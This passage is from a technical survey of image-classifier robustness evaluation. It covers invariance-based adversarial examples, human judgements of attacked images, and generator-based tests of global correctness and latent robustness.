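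In a second study, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, the same five researchers (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) consider whether a better distance than a norm could solve this problem. They define an ideal distance as one that places every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance and one labelled example per class could give each new image the label of its nearest example, and the labels would always match people's answers. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

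With any realistic distance, the training radius can be too small or too large. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people give an image a new label. If the radius is below ε*, larger changes that don't alter people's label may still fool the network. If it is above ε*, training teaches the network to keep the old label on an image that now shows something else.

### Images that change while the label stays

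Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier's oversensitivity to changes that don't affect an image's meaning. A classifier can also be too invariant, keeping its answer when the meaning changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activations. The later studies add a norm bound. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image within distance ε of a correctly classified original, where people give the altered image a new label but the network gives it the original's label.

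For example, an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is very robust in L∞, because the digits are already nearly black and white and a change of 0.3 or 0.4 rarely affects how a pixel rounds. But if someone adds grey strokes of brightness 0.45 that turn a 1 into a 4, the rounding erases them, and the network receives the same input as it would for the original 1.

To find such images for real networks, the five researchers used a method that doesn't depend on the network under test:

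1. Take a test digit, for example an 8, and the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those training digits within limits that should not affect their labels, such as 20 degrees of rotation, and pick the one closest to the 8. It might be a 3.
3. For an L0 attack, copy from the 3 only the clusters of pixels that turn the 8 into a 3. For an L∞ attack, move every pixel towards the 3 as far as the radius allows.

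One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the L∞ limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The L0 attack changed the label people gave in 55% of cases, altering about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The automated L∞ attack succeeded in 21% of cases at radius 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, compared with 26% and 88% for the handmade L∞ images.

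The threshold behind the automated figures is unclear. Both studies define a successful attack as one where at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The text of the 2019 study reports that 48 and 14 images out of 100 met that standard, but its table gives 55% and 21%. The higher figures probably count every image for which a new label was the most common answer. Either way, people see a different digit in a substantial share of images at a radius that the field had treated as safe for MNIST.

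Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks gave the new label that people gave. The table covers only the automated images that changed people's answers:

| Attack | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network adversarially trained at L∞ 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, radius 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row is a fair test of the trained network, which was never meant to withstand the attacks in the other two. That row is based on about 21 images, so the ordinary network got roughly seven right and the trained one none. The ordinary network's scores are also uncertain. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues had reported 0% agreement for an ordinary network on the L∞ images, the same as for the trained network, and 54% on the L0 images.

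Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often about the altered digits, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing images at 0.3 and above, whereas a network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness to PGD at 0.4.

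A classifier with a proof of robustness can still disagree with people. One MNIST network was proven to keep the test label on 87% of digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers on only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched people on just 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but treating it as a guarantee of correct answers wrongly assumes that the test label still applies everywhere in the ball.

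A network can be this invariant and still do well on ordinary MNIST test digits because those digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. The altered images have no counterpart in the data, so keeping the old label on them does not lower test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world, but in a tidied-up dataset it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number scores almost perfectly on the dataset and withstands any change of up to 0.99. Yet changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can flip the true label without affecting the classifier's answer. On MNIST, the count of bright pixels may play the role of the second number,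 since it helps to predict an 8 and survives L∞ noise of 0.4.

Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with a large radius still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

Without an upper limit on the change, it is easy to alter a picture drastically while the network keeps its label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 pictures until many looked like coloured noise, yet the attacked network kept the correct label with almost full confidence. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success. However, the evidence on human perception is thin. It consists of a pilot with five people and a test in which a second network, used in place of human viewers, fell to 48.5% accuracy.

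### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

The MNIST results leave open whether label changes matter at the radii used for photographs. The examples that Tramèr and colleagues collected from other work are well above 8/255. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people recognised over 80% of images altered by 8/255 as altered. But people can notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still recognise the horse.

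Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the original labels still fit the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their record-setting network got wrong. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fit. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise.

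On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.46%. Under this assumption, a network that classified images exactly as people do would score about 90% on the benchmark rather than 100%.

The figure is a rough estimate of the limit. The three people saw only 2,629 of the 10,000 images, and they misread some of those even before the attack, so the attack doesn't account for the whole shortfall. AutoAttack was also designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might find label-changing images in many more of the 10,000 balls, including balls where the network's unchanged answer counts as a success, so the true limit could be lower than 90%.

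Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid images explain why the highest attainable score is below 100% but not why the network is so far behind people.

Later evidence that networks and people fail together is anecdotal. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network and several image resolutions, and shows that attacks on it can change the picture in recognisable ways. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a test in which a lecture audience saw two pictures altered within 8/255 and chose from a short list of answers.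 Like the network, most of the audience took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures chosen by the inventor of the defence do not establish how common such shared mistakes are. Robust networks also make many mistakes that people don't. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which robust ImageNet networks disagreed with each other. On the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks predicted individual people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other people's majority answer predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

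### Realistic attackers and the case for norm-bounded tests

Gilmer and colleagues approach the norm from the side of security. They ask what a real attacker is free to do, and distinguish five sets of rules:

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | They found none that was compelling |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter and still be watchable |
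| Any input that arouses no suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera with guards nearby |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The norm ball comes closest to modelling an attacker whose changes to an input must be imperceptible. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" could find no convincing product or system where an attacker would face that constraint. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car misreads. But an attacker can cover the sign or knock it over, and cars have to cope with fallen signs anyway.

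They also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier. At the error rates of today's best CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker would need about 200 tries on average against an ordinary network (99.5% clean accuracy) and about 16 against the most robust one on RobustBench. The attack works only for somebody who doesn't mind which image gets through, so it wouldn't help the pirate, who has one particular match to stream.

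Defenders of norm-bounded tests can reply that the ball was never meant to model a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the test, explain the original reasoning. An altered image within a small enough ball has the same label as the test image at the centre, so a computer can score a classifier on any number of new inputs without asking people to label them. Researchers hoped that solutions to this easily scored toy problem would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that this hope had failed, because the best solutions optimised the score directly and did not generalise to other kinds of attack.

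The shared rules did make results comparable, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes AutoAttack, which depends on a fixed norm and radius, as a turning point for this. A numerical limit also lets outsiders check whether an attack stayed within the rules, which they could not do in the same way if the rule were that a picture must still show the same person. In 2024 a team reported reducing the accuracy of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence to nearly zero. Fort found that the team's code let the changes add up over successive rounds to as much as 160/255, twenty times the limit, and the team confirmed the error.

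Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. He thinks a test set of ordinary images doesn't represent deployment either, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. He recommends choosing a network based on how often one expects an attacker. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the CIFAR-10 figures above imply that the most robust network is more accurate overall only when attacks within 8/255 make up more than about 7% of inputs.

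The strongest argument for norm-bounded tests is that a network must pass them to be robust more broadly. An attacker who can change an image in any way that keeps its content can also make tiny changes, so a network that fails against tiny changes is vulnerable to that attacker too. This argument requires the correct label to stay the same throughout the ball. That is true for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, though apparently not for the 727 that people could no longer match to their labels. It is false for many MNIST digits at 0.4, where a network that gives the same answer over the whole ball must be wrong somewhere in it.

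Passing a norm-bounded test is not sufficient for robustness either. Gilmer and colleagues took the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken at L∞ radius 0.3, and changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the changes. Every digit remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, with no knowledge of the network's weights or training data. Half the time, they caused an error within six tries.

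## Global correctness: accuracy on everything a generator can draw

To measure global correctness, Fijalkow and Gupta replaced the usual few thousand test images with newly generated ones. Changing only the norm or radius of an attack keeps the same test images as starting points.

### One generator per class

Let G_c be the generator for class c. Feeding its output into the classifier C joins the two into a single network that turns a random code z into a label. Fijalkow and Gupta call C δ-correct if

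for every class c, P( C(G_c(z)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where each entry of z comes from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A digit classifier that is 0.05-correct therefore gives the intended label to at least 95% of generated 0s, at least 95% of generated 1s, and so on. The paper's stricter property, global robustness, also requires the label to survive small changes to z.

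The condition applies to each class separately, so one weak class can make a classifier fail it. Suppose a classifier gives the intended label to 99.9% of the images for each of nine digits and to 90% for the tenth. Its average is 98.91%, but it is not δ-correct for any δ below 0.10. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses the average instead and calls it latent generation accuracy. Fijalkow and Gupta's own results give one percentage per classifier, presumably also an average, so a weak digit would not be visible in them.

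### How many images are enough?

Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a deep generator, but sampling gives an estimate. The evaluator draws n random codes, generates the images and calculates the share p that the classifier gets right. The standard error of this Monte Carlo estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

With 10,000 images, the margin of error is about ±0.2 percentage points for a score of 98.87% and about ±0.5 points for a score of 93.17%. Fijalkow and Gupta state a precision of 10⁻², or one point, for 10,000 samples, which is the worst case and applies to a classifier that is right half the time.

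The formula doesn't include the number of pixels or the length of the code, so larger images take longer to generate, but the evaluator doesn't need more of them. Checking each class separately takes more images. With 1,000 per digit, the margin for a single digit at 98.87% is about ±0.7 points. Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. Even if a classifier gets all 10,000 images right, its error rate could be as high as 0.03%, or about one image in 3,300.

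### Robust networks on generated digits

Fijalkow and Gupta trained plain GANs on the standard MNIST training images, and augmented GANs on those images plus rotated, sheared and shifted copies. They also trained small, medium and large classifiers on each of these two datasets, and added two robustly trained networks from other teams. One was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other was trained by defensive distillation, in which a network is trained to reproduce the softened class probabilities of an earlier network.

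| Classifier | Plain GAN | Augmented GAN | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training images | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Medium, standard training images | 99.15% | 93.16% | 99.76% |
| Large, standard training images | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
| Small, augmented training images | 97.84% | 95.2% | 99.90% |
| Medium, augmented training images | 99.11% | 96.53% | 99.86% |
| Large, augmented training images | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
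| Mądry and colleagues | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.6% |
| Defensive distillation | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

The test-set column looks too high. Mądry and colleagues reported 98.8% for their own network, and even the small classifiers here match the best networks that Fijalkow and Gupta cite.

Fijalkow and Gupta argue that generated images reveal differences between classifiers that the test set doesn't. Scores do span 4.8 points on the augmented GAN, compared with 0.7 on the test set. But most of that spread reflects whether a classifier was trained on rotated and shifted digits, which adds 2.4 to 3.9 points depending on the classifier's size. Rotating and shifting the real test digits would probably have shown the same thing without a generator.

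The augmented column is also a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary digits. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared scores on generated images with real test accuracy for 324 classifiers of small colour photographs. When the GAN had learned from augmented images, its scores were misleading for classifiers trained without augmentation. Training the GAN without augmentation removed the problem.

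Fijalkow and Gupta conclude from the augmented column that robust training captures natural transformations such as rotation, even if they were absent from the training data. The Mądry network's results don't support this. On the augmented GAN, its 93.17% falls between the scores of the medium and large classifiers with ordinary training, and on the plain GAN it ties with the small one, which scores lowest of the three. The distilled network scores about one point above the best of the three on the augmented GAN, more than sampling error would explain. However, it is a single network, with no ordinarily trained network of the same design for comparison. Its advantage probably has little to do with robustness, since Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that defensive distillation gives hardly any protection against a good attack.

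The comparison shows that global correctness does not capture the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide. The Mądry network resists PGD far better than ordinary networks do, but its accuracy on generated digits is similar to theirs. Random codes, like random noise, almost never produce the rare inputs that an attacker would search for.

Buzhinsky and colleagues found the same on larger images. They trained some classifiers on pictures with visible random noise, which also gives some resistance to attacks and takes less computation than PGD training. The tasks were to recognise digits, to tell women from men in CelebA photographs, and to tell bedrooms from church exteriors in a collection of scenes called LSUN. The generated scores come from 10,000 images each:

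| Dataset | Ordinary network, real images | Ordinary network, generated images | Noise-trained network, real images | Noise-trained network, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 97.5% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| LSUN | 98.0% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

On CelebA, an attacker needed changes with an L2 norm about 3.5 times as large to fool the noise-trained network, yet that network scored 1.1 points lower on generated faces. On LSUN, it scored 1.4 points lower. Robustness to small pixel changes did not improve global correctness, which mostly followed ordinary accuracy.

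The LSUN results also show that generated images can be too easy to classify. The noise-trained network scored four points higher on them than on real photographs, although many of the generated scenes had visible flaws. The real LSUN test set has only 600 images, but its margin of error of about ±2 points is too small to explain the whole difference.

### Images that show the wrong digit

A generator for 8s sometimes produces a 3 or a smear. Let η be the share of generated images that don't show the intended digit. People would give all the other images the intended label, so scoring those images against the intended label or the human label gives the same result. Label errors can therefore shift a global correctness score by at most η.

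To estimate η, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. This gives an estimate of about 4%, but with so few images the true value could be between 1% and 10%.

At η = 4%, the Mądry network's measured accuracy of 98.87% is almost certainly inflated. The network missed the intended label on only 1.13% of the images, so it must have given the intended label to at least 2.87% that don't show that digit. The corrected accuracy depends on what is wrong with the four images behind the 4% estimate. If people see a different digit in all of the faulty images, the network's true accuracy is between 94.87% and 97.13%. If the faulty images show no digit at all, an evaluator might prefer to discard them, and accuracy on the rest would be between 98.8% and 100%.

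Fijalkow and Gupta suggest 96% as the score that would match human perception. All eight classifiers exceed it on the plain GAN. The classifiers and the GANs were trained on the same digits, so a classifier may well detect traces of an 8 in a smear that nobody can read. Scores above 96% may therefore partly reflect agreement with the generator's mistakes, and they don't show that the classifiers recognize digits better than people do.

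Label errors are likely to be more common among the apparent failures than among all generated images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors checked 25 generated MNIST images that had changed a classifier's answer and accepted only 11 (44%) as valid. Pulling the latent codes towards the average code, which makes the images more typical, raised the valid share to 80%, but pulling them further reduced it to 68%. These images came from a deliberate search for failures, so the rates may not apply to random draws. If 44% applied to the 113 errors that the Mądry network would make on 10,000 images, only about 50 would be genuine.

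Checking 113 images by hand takes little effort, but it corrects only the cases where the classifier was right and the intended label was wrong. To find images where both were wrong, people also have to check a random sample of the apparent successes.

Software testers who generate inputs for neural networks have run into the same problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) counts a misclassification only if people confirm that the image is valid and keeps its label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses several independent assessors for each image. Automatic filters are faster. To test how well they work, *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with effects such as snow, had people sort images into "class", "partly class" and "not class". But a filter can introduce its own bias. If it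 rejects images that are hard for another network to recognise, it will also remove valid images that would have exposed the classifier's weaknesses.

### The distance between generated and real images

Even if every label is right, generated images may differ from real ones. One way to express the difference is total variation distance, which Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, define as

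TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of images A.

P(A) is the probability that a real image belongs to A, and Q(A) is the same probability for a generated image. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if some set contains all the real images and none of the generated ones.

Let A be the set of images to which the classifier gives the same label as people. P(A) is its accuracy on real images and Q(A) is its accuracy on generated ones. These accuracies differ by at most TV, because TV is the largest difference between P and Q on any set. Label errors can add at most η to the gap, so a global correctness score differs from real accuracy by at most TV + η. With a TV of 0.03 and an η of 0.04, for example, a score of 98.87% would guarantee an accuracy of at least 91.87% on real digits.

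Actual generators are much further from real data than that. If a network can tell real images from generated ones in an equal mixture with accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) reports nearly perfect accuracy at this task on images from GANs when the network works directly on pixels. Odunlami and colleagues found that a network can also separate photographs almost perfectly from the output of four current text-to-image models, even though many of the generated images look photorealistic. An accuracy of 99% means a TV of at least 0.98, and the bound then allows almost any accuracy on real images.

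They also showed that a classifier can come close to this worst case. They used captions of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears to generate 32,200 matching images, then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. The network had an error rate of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, and no test on generated images alone would have revealed its failure on real ones.

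Such a network would have to be built deliberately. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 ordinary architectures on generated images and found that, across architectures, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). They attribute this to the way neural networks generalise, since the data alone can't explain it.

The TV bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible classifier. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived a bound for one given classifier. They divide the space of inputs into small regions around a few real, labelled examples and compare the classifier's loss on real and generated points in the same region. With unlimited samples, the bound becomes

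true error ≥ error on generated data − average difference in loss within regions.

The correction is small if the classifier treats generated images much like their real neighbours, even if another network could easily distinguish the two. The method still needs some real labels. Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested it on simulated data and tables of numbers, so its value for images is unproven.

The best evidence that generated images can stand in for a test set comes from Zhang and colleagues. They used images from a GAN trained on the CIFAR-10 training set to predict the test accuracy of classifiers with many different architectures. The simplest prediction, that test accuracy equals accuracy on generated images, had an R² of 0.804. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the R² was 0.918. In the classifiers' feature space, the generated images were closer to the test images than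 to the training images, although the GAN was not trained on the test set. This helps explain why classifiers that had nearly memorised their training images did not get inflated scores on the generated ones. All the classifiers were trained in the standard way, so the result may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

### What a generator leaves out

Fijalkow and Gupta assume that generative models produce a wide variety of images, but GANs often omit whole kinds of image, a fault known as mode dropping. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network that labels every pixel by object type to compare 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. When the researchers used the generator to reconstruct real photographs containing them, it usually left them out and filled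 in the background. The pictures looked fine, so a person looking through samples would not have noticed what was missing.

Suppose a generator of 7s never draws the version with a bar through the stem, and a classifier reads every barred 7 as a 2. These errors don't affect the classifier's global correctness score, however many samples the evaluator takes. If a generator leaves out a share m of real images and draws the rest in the right proportions, a classifier that scores s can have any accuracy on real images from (1 − m)s to (1 − m)s + m. For s = 98.87% and m = 10%, the range is 89.0% to 99.0%.

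GAN training does little to prevent such gaps. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains that one common form of the training objective penalises a GAN heavily for producing implausible images but only mildly for failing to produce plausible ones. A GAN can therefore do well on this objective by concentrating on a few kinds of convincing image.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes using the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. The paradox is that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Similarly, if a sample of s generated images often contains near-duplicates, the generator can probably produce only about s² distinct images. Duplicates in samples of 100 would suggest about 10,000 images, and testing a classifier on many more than that would add little. The estimate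 can be far too low if the generator produces one image very often and a huge number of others rarely, though this would itself be a fault in the generator.

### The choice of generator

To see how much their scores depend on the generator, Fijalkow and Gupta divided a larger collection of handwritten digits, EMNIST, into two halves with about 17,000 images of each digit. They trained GANs identically on each half, and every classifier scored much the same with both. This rules out a large effect from the particular images used to train a GAN, but it can't reveal faults that the GANs share because of their common design and similar training data. A different kind of training data does matter, since the Mądry network scores 5.7 points lower in their main table with the augmented GAN than with the plain one.

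The generator's design matters even more on harder datasets. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) used the same quantity, a classifier's accuracy on generated images, to grade generators. The MNIST classifier scored 99.3% on real digits and 99.2% on generated ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier scored 92.8% on real test images, but 87.3%, 85.0%, 80.7%, 58.2% and 47.1% on images from five generators. The classifier was the same each time, so the differences between those five scores come entirely from the generators.

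A low score can therefore mean a bad classifier or a bad generator. The 2026 study *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* reports that an existing skin-lesion classifier recognised 833 of 1,000 generated melanomas. It uses this 83.3% to evaluate the images, whereas Fijalkow and Gupta would have used it to evaluate the classifier. A high score is also ambiguous, because, as Shmelkov and colleagues point out, a generator that has memorised a single training image would do very well.

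Today's generators produce far better pictures. *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 CIFAR-10-format images from three modern generators, and classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 score up to 96.86% on it. But better pictures don't necessarily make a better test. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. Classifiers trained on real photographs were increasingly accurate on images from newer models, but those images were also less varied.

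Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety by coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image near them in the feature space of a vision network. When the prompt was only a class name, many newer models produced images clustered in a small part of that space, leaving much of the real data uncovered. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs improved coverage considerably but did little for fine texture. With the prompt "brown bear", a classifier may therefore score higher on a newer model's images than on an older model's simply because the bears are more alike. The paper recommends reporting coverage alongside measures of image quality, and it is just as important to report it alongside a global correctness score.

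The most robust CIFAR-10 networks learned mostly from images that a diffusion model generated. New images from the same model would closely resemble the networks' training data, so a meaningful test of global correctness would need a different generator.

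## Latent robustness: changing the generator's input instead of the pixels

The network of Mądry and colleagues scores much like an ordinary one on global correctness because nobody attacks the generated images. The test of latent robustness includes an attacker, who changes the latent code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code of an 8 may tilt the digit or thicken its strokes, and the result is still an image that the generator can produce.

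### Robustness around a random code

Fijalkow and Gupta call a classifier C (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

P( for every z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε, C(G_c(z′)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with z and G_c as in the definition of δ-correctness. This is their definition of global robustness. The radius ε limits how far an attacker may move the code, and δ is the share of codes at which the attacker may succeed. A (0.1, 0.05)-robust digit classifier gives the intended label to everything within 0.1 of the code for at least 95% of the codes of each digit. With ε = 0 the definition turns into δ-correctness, so a classifier can't be robust at more codes than it gets right.

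The definition is useful only if neighbouring codes produce similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta tested this with a random walk through the latent space. They started from a random code and repeatedly added a small random vector to it, and the generated 8 changed shape gradually. They concluded that the generator is continuous almost everywhere.

A generator made of standard neural-network layers is continuous, but how fast the image changes as the code moves matters more. A random walk measures this poorly because it averages over directions, while an attacker picks the worst one. The speed also differs between generators. If one generator's images change twice as fast as another's, the same ε allows roughly twice the change, so a value of ε means little unless the generator is specified.

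### Realistic adversarial examples

In principle, an evaluator can check this property by sampling many codes and proving for each one that no code within ε changes the label. Fijalkow and Gupta put the time for one proof at between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week for a single classifier and a single ε. They judged this impractical for comparing classifiers and looked for counterexamples instead, although later tools can verify some properties through a generator.

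They define a realistic adversarial example as a generated image G(z) for which some code z′ within ε of z produces an image with a different predicted label. Suppose the aim is to make the classifier read a generated 8 as a 3. They wrote two searches for this:

- The black-box search draws a random code and tries ten small random changes to it. It keeps the change that most raises the classifier's score for 3, and repeats this for 16 steps. If the label has not changed by then, it starts again from a new code.
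- The white-box search uses gradient ascent. Each step is z ← z + (ε/16) · ∇s₃(G₈(z)), where s₃ is the classifier's score for 3 and the gradient runs back through the classifier and the generator as if they were one network.

Both searches found examples in less than a minute, and the published ones include images that fool the network of Mądry and colleagues.

This evidence is limited because a single example refutes only perfect robustness, the case δ = 0. Showing that a classifier is not (ε, 0.05)-robust would require starting from many random codes and succeeding on clearly more than 5% of them for some digit, but Fijalkow and Gupta give no success rates. Also, neither search, as printed, checks that the final code is still within ε of the first.

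Nobody checked whether the altered image was still an 8, either. The definition requires only that the two predicted labels differ, so it also counts cases where the 8 really becomes a 3 and the classifier is right both times. Training the generator only on 8s makes this less likely. But people failed to correctly identify four of the 100 generated digits they saw, and searching for a high "3" score will tend to find such images.

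### Noise that keeps codes plausible

Buzhinsky and colleagues replaced the hunt for single examples with scores. They start either from generated images or from real ones, which they turn into a code and then rebuild with the generator:

| Metric | Starting images | Attack | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent generation accuracy | Generated | None | Share classified correctly |
| Latent reconstruction accuracy | Real, then rebuilt | None | Share classified correctly |
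| Latent adversarial generation accuracy | Generated | Within a fixed latent radius | Share on which the attack fails |
| Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy | Real, then rebuilt | Within a fixed latent radius | Share on which the attack fails |
| Latent adversarial severity (one version for each kind of image) | Either | No fixed radius | Average latent distance to the nearest error found |

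The two adversarial accuracies are the latent counterparts of robust accuracy. Severity corresponds to the average distance to an error in pixel space.

An attacker who may add anything to a code can push it into a region the generator never saw in training, where the images are often meaningless. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore built their attack on a kind of noise that leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. Let every entry of a code l come from a standard normal distribution, and let δl be independent noise from the same distribution. The sum l + ε·δl has variance 1 + ε² in each entry, so its entries are too spread out. Dividing by the square root of that variance corrects this:

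l′ = (l + ε·δl) / √(1 + ε²)

Each entry of l′ still has variance 1 for any ε. Here ε is the amount of noise, whereas in Fijalkow and Gupta's definition it is a radius. At ε = 0 the code is unchanged, and as ε grows l′ approaches a fresh random draw.

For ε = 0.5, the divisor is √1.25, or about 1.118. Dividing by it shrinks the original code by 10.6%, to 0.894 times its size, and the noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.447 to each entry. The squares of 0.894 and 0.447 are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1. At ε = 1, the code shrinks by 29.3%, and the noise and code contribute equally.

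The attacker replaces the random noise with a chosen change Δl, added to the shrunken code. The probability density of normal noise depends only on its length, so restricting the attacker to likely changes keeps the result within an L2 ball around the shrunken code. Buzhinsky and colleagues divided the length of Δl by the square root of its number of entries, a scaling that gives a typical code a length of 1. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 on faces and scenes and 0.3 on digits. They ran PGD in the latent space with 12 restarts to find the worst change.

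Shrinking a code makes the image slightly more average for its class, but faces generated from shrunken codes still looked close to the originals. Shrinking also offsets the attack's tendency to lengthen the code. With ε = 0.5, about half of the smallest successful changes to faces left visible flaws. The images were better with ε = 1.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than a change found by search, as in pixel space. At ε = 0.5 the noise has a scaled length of about 0.45. An ordinary classifier got the reconstruction of one image wrong but was right on 82.5% of the noisy versions. A change of length 0.1 found by search, less than a quarter as long as the noise, fooled ordinary classifiers on about two thirds of reconstructed faces at the same ε.

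### Noise-trained networks on faces and scenes

Buzhinsky and colleagues trained the classifiers they call robust on images with Gaussian noise, not on PGD attacks. For the 2023 journal version of their paper, they trained three classifiers of each kind, robust and ordinary, and averaged the results. On CelebA faces, the pixel changes needed to fool the noise-trained classifiers were about four times as large as those needed to fool the ordinary ones. But at ε = 1, the noise-trained classifiers had lower latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy, 18.8% against 26.3% for the ordinary ones. On LSUN scenes, they scored 29.4% against 39.5%.

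With 600 test images, the margin of error for a single classifier's score near 25% is about ±3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The full results for faces at ε = 1 are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel severity | Latent reconstruction severity | Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one epoch only | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.065 | 16.9% |
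| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 26.3% |
| Augmented images | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.084 | 25.4% |
| Noisy images | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.079 | 18.8% |
| Augmented and noisy images | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.074 | 16.3% |

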